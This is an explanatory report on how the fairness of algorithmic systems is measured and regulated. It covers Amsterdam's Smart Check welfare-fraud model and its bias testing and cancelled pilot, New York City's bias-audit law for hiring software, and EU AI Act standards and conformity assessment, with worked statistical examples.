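The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The impact ratio in New York City's hiring law also compares the rates at which a system selects people from each group.

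The measures disagree partly because the share of applications that needed investigation differed between the groups. The percentages imply that it was about 47% for the Dutch applications in this data and 60% for the non-Dutch ones. City staff judged which applications needed investigation, and the city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the gap may reflect bias.

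A simpler example is an imaginary model that finds 60% of the applications that need investigating in each of two groups and wrongly flags the same number of people in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications that need investigating | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 60 |
| False positive share | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
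| False discovery rate | 60 / 120 = 50% | 60 / 180 = 33% |

The model is fair by Amsterdam's measure, but half of its flags in group A are wrong, compared with a third in group B. To lower group A's share of wrong flags (its false discovery rate) to a third, the model would have to cut the number of wrong flags in that group from 60 to 30. Group B would then have twice as many needless investigations as group A. The model could equalise both measures by finding only 60 of the 200 problem applications in group B, but it would then find 60% of the problem applications in group A and only 30% in group B.

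A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in stating that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But no model can equalise every measure while it still makes mistakes and the groups' underlying rates differ. Even in the table, an applicant who has done nothing wrong has a 6.7% chance of being flagged in group A (60 / 900) and a 7.5% chance in group B (60 / 800).

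Amsterdam chose its measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on efficiency. This choice is defensible for a welfare office, but it is as much political as technical.

### Correcting the model

By the city's measure, the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

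The city tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whose applications needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whose did. The model can then improve its predictions by picking up on any feature that hints at nationality. The developers could remove that incentive with these weights:

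| Past cases | Number × weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Western, needed investigating | 40 × 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, did not | 60 × 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, needed investigating | 60 × 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, did not | 40 × 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group needs investigating, so nationality no longer predicts who does. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

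On the test data, the correction made the false positive share almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and internal testing suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, as one would expect from the table of four measures. A larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants was already wrong, and the correction reduced wrong flags for the other group.

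The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and reweighting also widened this difference. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model that is fair to migrants overall may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that testing gets harder as the groups get smaller.

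The city had some warning that such corrections are unreliable. *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, from the Dutch statistics office CBS, describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in October 2020. She found that formulas for making algorithms fairer do not always work as intended, and that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends mainly on the quality of the original data.

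### What happened in the pilot

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Sources give different dates for this pilot: April to August 2023 (Openresearch.amsterdam), April to July (the Algorithm Register) and June to August (Lighthouse Reports). Pulitzer Center reports that officials had set the start for March.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers had been at finding applications that needed investigating.

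Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no up-to-date human results to compare it with, but Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed each application at the same time. If the city had randomly assigned some applications to the old process, it could have compared the two directly.

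Lighthouse Reports has the more detailed evidence, but it needed the city's help to produce it. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports considers the two sets of results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. Amsterdam was still unusually open. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never tested its own welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said the same of its system.

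The Algorithm Register is a poor substitute for this kind of access. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still contains pre-pilot claims that the model judges applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally.

### How the bias could change direction

Investigations increased because more than half of the training cases needed investigating, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The model therefore overestimated how likely problems were, and with a cut-off of 0.56 it flagged too many people. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but that would not necessarily have changed which groups the model wrongly flagged most.

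Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. The correction may have been too strong for the new applicants. In the earlier data, the model's false positive share was 4 percentage points higher for non-Dutch applicants. If reweighting shifted the balance by those 4 points, but the uncorrected gap among the 2023 applicants would have been only 1 point, Dutch applicants would end up 3 points worse off. Real corrections do not move every group by a fixed amount, but the example shows how a correction that fits one set of applications can be too large for another, which is a failure of external validity.

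Human judgement may also have contributed, because city staff decided whether each flag was right. If investigators cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily than other applicants, more of the flags on those groups would count as wrong. This would fit the pattern in the caseworkers' own results. But people also judged the flags in the earlier test, which showed the opposite pattern, so human judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

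Some of the change could be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% less likely to 62% more likely. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people, the interval would barely exclude equal rates. The pilot was therefore too small to estimate a difference this size precisely, which may be what the city meant by "inconclusive".

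### Why the city stopped

The project's managers did not think the results justified scrapping Smart Check, and one of them, Paul de Koning, suggested testing it for another 12 months. With the invented numbers above, a study would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% difference between men and women. That is four times as many as the pilot covered, so a year might have been just enough.

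Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, this was because the project could not meet a requirement to prevent unintended discrimination "with certainty". Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended ending the pilot, partly because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. The city council agreed to the alderman's decision in April 2024.

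No screening process, including one run by people, can meet a standard of certainty. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely. A more useful condition would have set a maximum difference between groups, required a comparison with caseworkers and specified how many applications the pilot needed. But the city had also promised fewer investigations and better targeting. If Lighthouse Reports is right that the model delivered neither, the city had good reason to stop even without clear evidence of bias.

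### Did the process work?

In one view, the process worked, because a failed pilot is a normal result of careful testing. The city looked for bias before the model affected anyone, tried to correct it, ran a limited pilot and stopped when the results were poor. It spent about €500,000 on development and €35,000 on Deloitte's work, which is little compared with the harm the childcare scandal caused.

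Critics reply that the city spent years working out how to build the model fairly before deciding whether to build one at all. The Participation Council had raised that question in March 2022. Elected city council members heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, asked whether the money would have been better spent on hiring people to contact residents in need. De Zwart wondered why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

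Better fairness tests would not resolve these objections. Even a model with equal error rates would process thousands of people's data to find a small number of problems. Safeguards may not persuade the people affected either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. Their trust is distinct from the system's trustworthiness, but an assessment of the system's purpose should include their reasons for rejecting it.

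Amnesty International takes the objection furthest. In June 2026 it called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*).

The strongest reply to the critics is that profiling continued after Amsterdam stopped Smart Check. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that many of de Zwart's concerns apply to caseworkers too. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

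The process worked as a test of the model but not as a way to decide whether to start. The approvals and early bias tests all supported going ahead, and only live use showed that the model did not do its job. The city could have used the first step of an impact assessment, describing the purpose, to compare Smart Check with better training for caseworkers, simpler forms or no extra screening.

### Do impact assessments change decisions?

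There is little systematic research on this question. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that government AI in employment and welfare has drawn plenty of scrutiny but comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use. Without such evaluations, it is hard to know whether an assessment improved a system.

Smart Check provides some evidence, from a single case, of how such checks affect a system. The Participation Council's advice led the city to remove variables, the bias test led to reweighting, and the pilot led to cancellation. The public record does not show what, if anything, changed because of the IAMA or the other formal assessments. They may have prompted the bias tests, or the developers may have planned those anyway.

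Critical findings have had less effect in other Dutch cases. Since 2022, the national benefits agency has used an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so it can offer them help. In May 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported serious flaws, including a risk that agency staff who look for fraud would use what parents disclosed. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

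An internal study can also go unpublished for months. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an analysis by the fraud unit's parent agency, UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits. The analysis found that people with non-Dutch surnames were fined more often and more harshly. UWV's board had the analysis from December 2025. After journalists revealed it, the minister called for an investigation in October 2026.

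The Participation Council raised the earliest objection to Smart Check. Amsterdam's city council abolished that body in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly, according to Gemeente Amsterdam (2024). The city said it would design a replacement and meanwhile consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

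## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring software

New York City prescribes a measure of fairness for every employer that relies on software to screen job applicants, whereas Amsterdam chose one for a single model of its own. Local Law 144 requires these employers to hire an independent auditor each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. In late 2023, researchers looked for audits by 391 employers and found 18. Two years later, state auditors concluded that the city's enforcement was ineffective.

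### What employers have to do

The city enacted the law in 2021. It took effect on 1 January 2023, and the city's consumer and worker protection department began enforcing it on 5 July. The official guidance, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and the city's employment agencies. The employer or agency is responsible for compliance, even if another company built the tool. It must:

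- use the tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year
- publish a summary of the latest audit, including the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose group is unknown
- tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool will assess

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. For example, if a tool's score counts for 40% of a decision, the law applies when two other factors count for 30% each, but not when an interview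 counts for 60%.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

The auditor has to calculate two numbers for each group:

selection rate = people selected / people assessed

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that give scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

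The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) describes these calculations as consistent with federal guidelines on hiring. Under those guidelines, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 (four-fifths) as evidence that a selection method puts one group at a disadvantage, which is called adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

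Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and still comply, although other laws against discrimination continue to apply. Claims that a tool has "passed" its audit therefore rely on a standard from outside the law. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor who declared that tools had passed even though most applicants' race or sex was unknown.

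### How much a ratio of 0.75 proves

The women's ratio of 0.75 is below the guideline, but chance could explain it. Treating the applicants as a sample of the people the tool might assess, a standard approximation gives

SE(ln ratio) = √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/40 − 1/100) = 0.196

95% interval = 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.196) = 0.51 to 1.10

The data are compatible with both a tool that selects women half as often as men and one that slightly favours women. The same ratio is much stronger evidence with a thousand people in each group than with ten.

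| People in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 to 2.52 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 |

With ten people in each group, the approximation is rough, but the ratio is clearly uninformative because selecting one more woman would raise it from 0.75 to 1. With a thousand in each group, there is strong evidence that the tool selects women less often, though the true ratio could still be slightly above 0.8.

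Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that the EEOC's standard for adverse impact combines the 0.8 threshold with a test of statistical significance. For the test, the difference between the two selection rates, divided by its standard error, must be at least 1.96. In the example with 100 people per group, the result is 0.10 / 0.067 = 1.48. With the same selection rates, the result would reach 1.96 if each group had about 175 people.

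New York has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some very unreliable ratios but also means that small groups can go unreported. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations of the two. With that many ratios, one may fall below 0.8 by chance.

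### What the ratio leaves out

A tool that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but would be useless for hiring. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under civil rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. New York's law does not require audits to check this.

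NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes the objection that an audit based only on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. A low ratio can come from an unfair test or from a fair test of a skill that is less common in one group of applicants. The ratio also does not account for which decisions were mistakes, so it can conflict with the error-based measures that Amsterdam considered.

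The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. A tool that rejected everyone over 55 could still have perfect impact ratios. *Null Compliance* (2024), the study of 391 employers, notes that the first algorithmic hiring case settled with the EEOC involved software that automatically rejected older applicants.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may set a higher cut-off and interview only the top tenth. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But if the 40 highest scorers are 28 men and 12 women, the ratio of interview rates is 12 / 28 = 0.43.

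An audit can combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different kinds of job, and this can hide disparities at each employer. For example, if the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another, each employer has an impact ratio of 0.6. The pooled ratio is 1 because the tool selects 80 of 200 people from each group overall.

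Bommasani and colleagues found this problem in real data from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. They analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But at 10.6% of the positions with enough data, Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

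Only about 40% of the applicants stated their race, and many were outside the United States, so the exact percentages may not hold for New York. The study still shows that results can differ widely between jobs even when the average looks reassuring. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance does not address this distinction.

Employers often lack data on applicants' race or sex, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues found such gaps in 83% of the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. To see how much the gaps could matter, suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 36 / 150 = 0.24 and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.43.

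By this extreme method, 70% of the published ratios the researchers could check might really be below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was still 28%.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that in one such audit, a random-number function had generated the applicants' scores, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

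### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

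The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting these numbers. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and withheld the results, posted them where the students didn't look, or sent its notices by email. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider usually can't tell which explanation applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

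The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. A later search might find more audits, but it would still be impossible to calculate the share of employers that comply, because nobody knows how many the law covers.

The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2023 sample were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market violate the four-fifths guideline, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though the researchers could not establish why.

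Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a low impact ratio could help applicants or regulators bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they examined. This is consistent with the earlier result, because an audit counts toward the 53% even if only one of its many ratios is low. Their sample was also larger and included audits posted by software vendors.

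### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

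Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints. This is poor evidence of compliance because the helpline lost most test calls. Applicants also have little reason to complain if nobody tells them that software rejected them.

The city reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence and the data they used. These were not proven violations, but such a large disagreement over the same companies means that the city's review was not a reliable measurement. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comparison also doesn't cover employers that published no audit.

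The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of the technology office's expertise. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches that didn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had identified.

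The refusals weaken the department's defence, because it cannot learn how common breaches are by waiting for complaints. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no proactive investigatory powers, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors found the law allows proactive enforcement. The department's review of 32 companies shows that it can at least check published audits without a complaint.

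### What changed in 2026

The department now has more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city is moving from warnings about AI towards a more concrete strategy. More inspectors could find missing audits, but none of these measures changes what an audit has to calculate.

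Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different rules. Washington Legal Foundation explains that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whereas New York City's audit law does not prohibit this. Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's bias tests when someone sues for discrimination.

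Local Law 144 requires disclosure and leaves any action on the results to other laws. A low impact ratio may now have fewer consequences under federal law. A 2025 executive order challenged the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, and Burrows describes the Trump administration as attacking that protection.

### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Defenders of the law can argue that even a narrow audit creates a record that would not otherwise exist, and that a legal requirement gives auditors a market in which to develop their methods. The first argument has some merit. Gerchick and colleagues compiled the audits into a public dataset, and they could find the random scores and missing applicants only because employers had to publish something.

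But the record is selective and hard to keep. The city does not collect the audits centrally, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Many audits also lacked a version number, so a better ratio in the second year could reflect a change in the tool, the applicants or the data.

The evidence that the audit market is healthy is weaker. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, three of which produced 56% of the reports. One of those three, DCI Consulting Group, sells audits to employers and published Timko and Schmidt's account of the state audit. The city does not approve auditors. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but their client still chooses them. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models have the same problem. *Auditing Work*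 (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime.

A narrow audit is therefore worth keeping as a minimum, as long as nobody presents it as proof of fairness. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, with permanent copies and a standard format with version numbers, while Bommasani and colleagues want separate results for each position. The city could also require every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then check a sample of the declarations, which would help show whether an employer with no audit is exempt or breaking the law.

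## The EU AI Act: technical standards as proof of compliance

The European Union's AI Act requires much broader evidence than New York City's law, which prescribes one calculation for one kind of software. Like the New York law, the Act covers hiring tools, but it also covers credit scoring, medical devices and many other uses that it classes as high-risk. It leaves most technical detail to standards bodies. If a company follows an officially recognised standard, the law presumes that it complies with the requirements that standard covers. The first standard for the Act, on quality management, gained this status in October 2026, while those on risk, data and bias were still in preparation. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

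### How a standard becomes proof

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. A provider, which is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, could defend its own interpretation of "appropriate". Standards offer a safer route:

1. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act's requirements. It first did so in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.
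2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, drafts each standard.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft in an "enquiry", and normally hold a formal vote later.
4. The Commission checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission submits it for citation in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.
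5. The law then presumes that a system which follows the cited standard meets the requirements that the standard covers.

Standards written at the Commission's request are called harmonised standards. They are voluntary, so a provider can prove compliance in another way. A national authority can rebut the presumption of compliance by showing that a particular system breaks the law. But a provider that doesn't follow the standards has to make its own case for compliance, so the standards will probably determine what most providers test.

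### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, the assessment involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for such work.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider may do it alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
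| Other listed uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

The rule in the second row comes from Article 43, and *Article 43 Conformity assessment* reproduces its wording. If a biometric system is for the police or immigration authorities and needs outside assessment, a public supervisor assesses it instead of a notified body.

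For biometrics, following a standard therefore helps to prove compliance and also lets the provider avoid an outside assessor. Something similar applies to products. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own compliance if they follow standards. The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 so that these manufacturers can use that option only if they have also followed standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on high-risk systems.

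Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* explains how self-assessment works. The provider confirms that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the requirements for the system, and checks that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to examine the system before it goes on sale. New York is stricter and requires employers to use an independent auditor for a hiring tool that its European provider could assess alone.

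### What the Act demands as evidence

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that classifies emergency calls, such as a program that listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher when a caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. The provider itself would assess such a program, unless the program also counted as a medical device, in which case the medical device procedure would apply under the Omnibus.

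The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. As with preregistering a medical trial, fixing the threshold in advance keeps the provider from choosing one that fits the results.

Suppose the provider decides that the program must catch at least 90% of cardiac arrests. It tests the program on recordings of 50 real arrests, and the program passes by catching 46, or 92%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. A program that really catches only 85% of arrests would pass this test about 22% of the time. With 500 recordings, the same program would pass less than once in 1,000 tests.

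The Act does not specify how many cases a test needs or define "probabilistic threshold". A provider could reasonably read the term as requiring only a percentage. A better threshold would also account for chance, for example by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 90%.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must withstand errors and faults as well as possible, so the emergency program should cope with a bad phone line or a shouting bystander. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that suitable ones did not exist for every use when the law passed.

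**Article 27** requires some deployers (the organisations that use a system), rather than its provider, to carry out a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before they first use certain high-risk systems. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do this for any system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except in critical infrastructure. The duty also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. An ordinary private company that uses hiring software doesn't have to carry out an assessment.

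For the emergency program, a public ambulance service would have to describe:

- how its dispatchers will use the program
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, such as callers with strong accents
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, given what the provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the program
- what the service will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

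The service must then send the results to the national supervisor and update the assessment if any of these details change. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. It also requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, to produce a questionnaire for deployers.

The contents required by Article 27 omit some of the most important questions from Amsterdam's experience with its welfare-fraud model. The article does not expressly require a deployer to compare using the system with not using it, or to consult the people affected. A deployer could choose to do both, but could also complete every required item without asking whether to buy the system at all.

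### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The quality management standard, EN 18286, appears to be the only one to have completed the whole process by early December 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Official Journal citation followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider should organise its work, so following it is evidence that a company has sound procedures but gives no presumption that any particular product is accurate or fair.

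Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from the Luxembourg government, shows the other main projects as of July.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; cited in October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for enquiry, dated May |
| Trustworthiness: logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Logging draft sent out for enquiry, dated May; others in development |
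| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Framework for conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The list includes a standard on evaluating computer vision but no general standard on accuracy and robustness, the subject of Article 15. It covers only major projects, and other documents give the parts of the trustworthiness series different titles, so a general standard may be in preparation under another name.

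In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up delayed standards by skipping the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary, and says the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. However, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a provider could gain the presumption of conformity by following a version with a fault that somebody had already reported. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the drafting committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus.

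### When the rules apply

The Omnibus gives two reasons for postponing the high-risk rules: the standards are late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities that will supervise compliance.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, including the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
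| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same system, so a provider that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can still sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. If a public ambulance service were already using the emergency program when the rules started to apply, its provider would have until August 2030 to comply. Some systems that affect people in 2028 will therefore have none of the evidence described above.

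### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and reduce the risks they find.

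No harmonised standard covers this work yet. Developers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice and use it to show compliance. The Omnibus notes that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so following the code is weaker legal proof than following a cited standard.

Appendix 3 of the code's chapter on safety and security requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result does not come from a flaw in the method. Developers can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that test data did not leak into training. They can support external validity by documenting how the test conditions differ from real use.

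These requirements address many of the faults in the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where leaked answers damaged internal validity and unpublished audit labels prevented outsiders from recalculating scores. Unlike NIST's guidance, they also require developers who sign the code to report their evaluations to the AI Office. But the appendix doesn't set a minimum sample size or an acceptable difference between test and real use, so a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether an evaluation is good enough.

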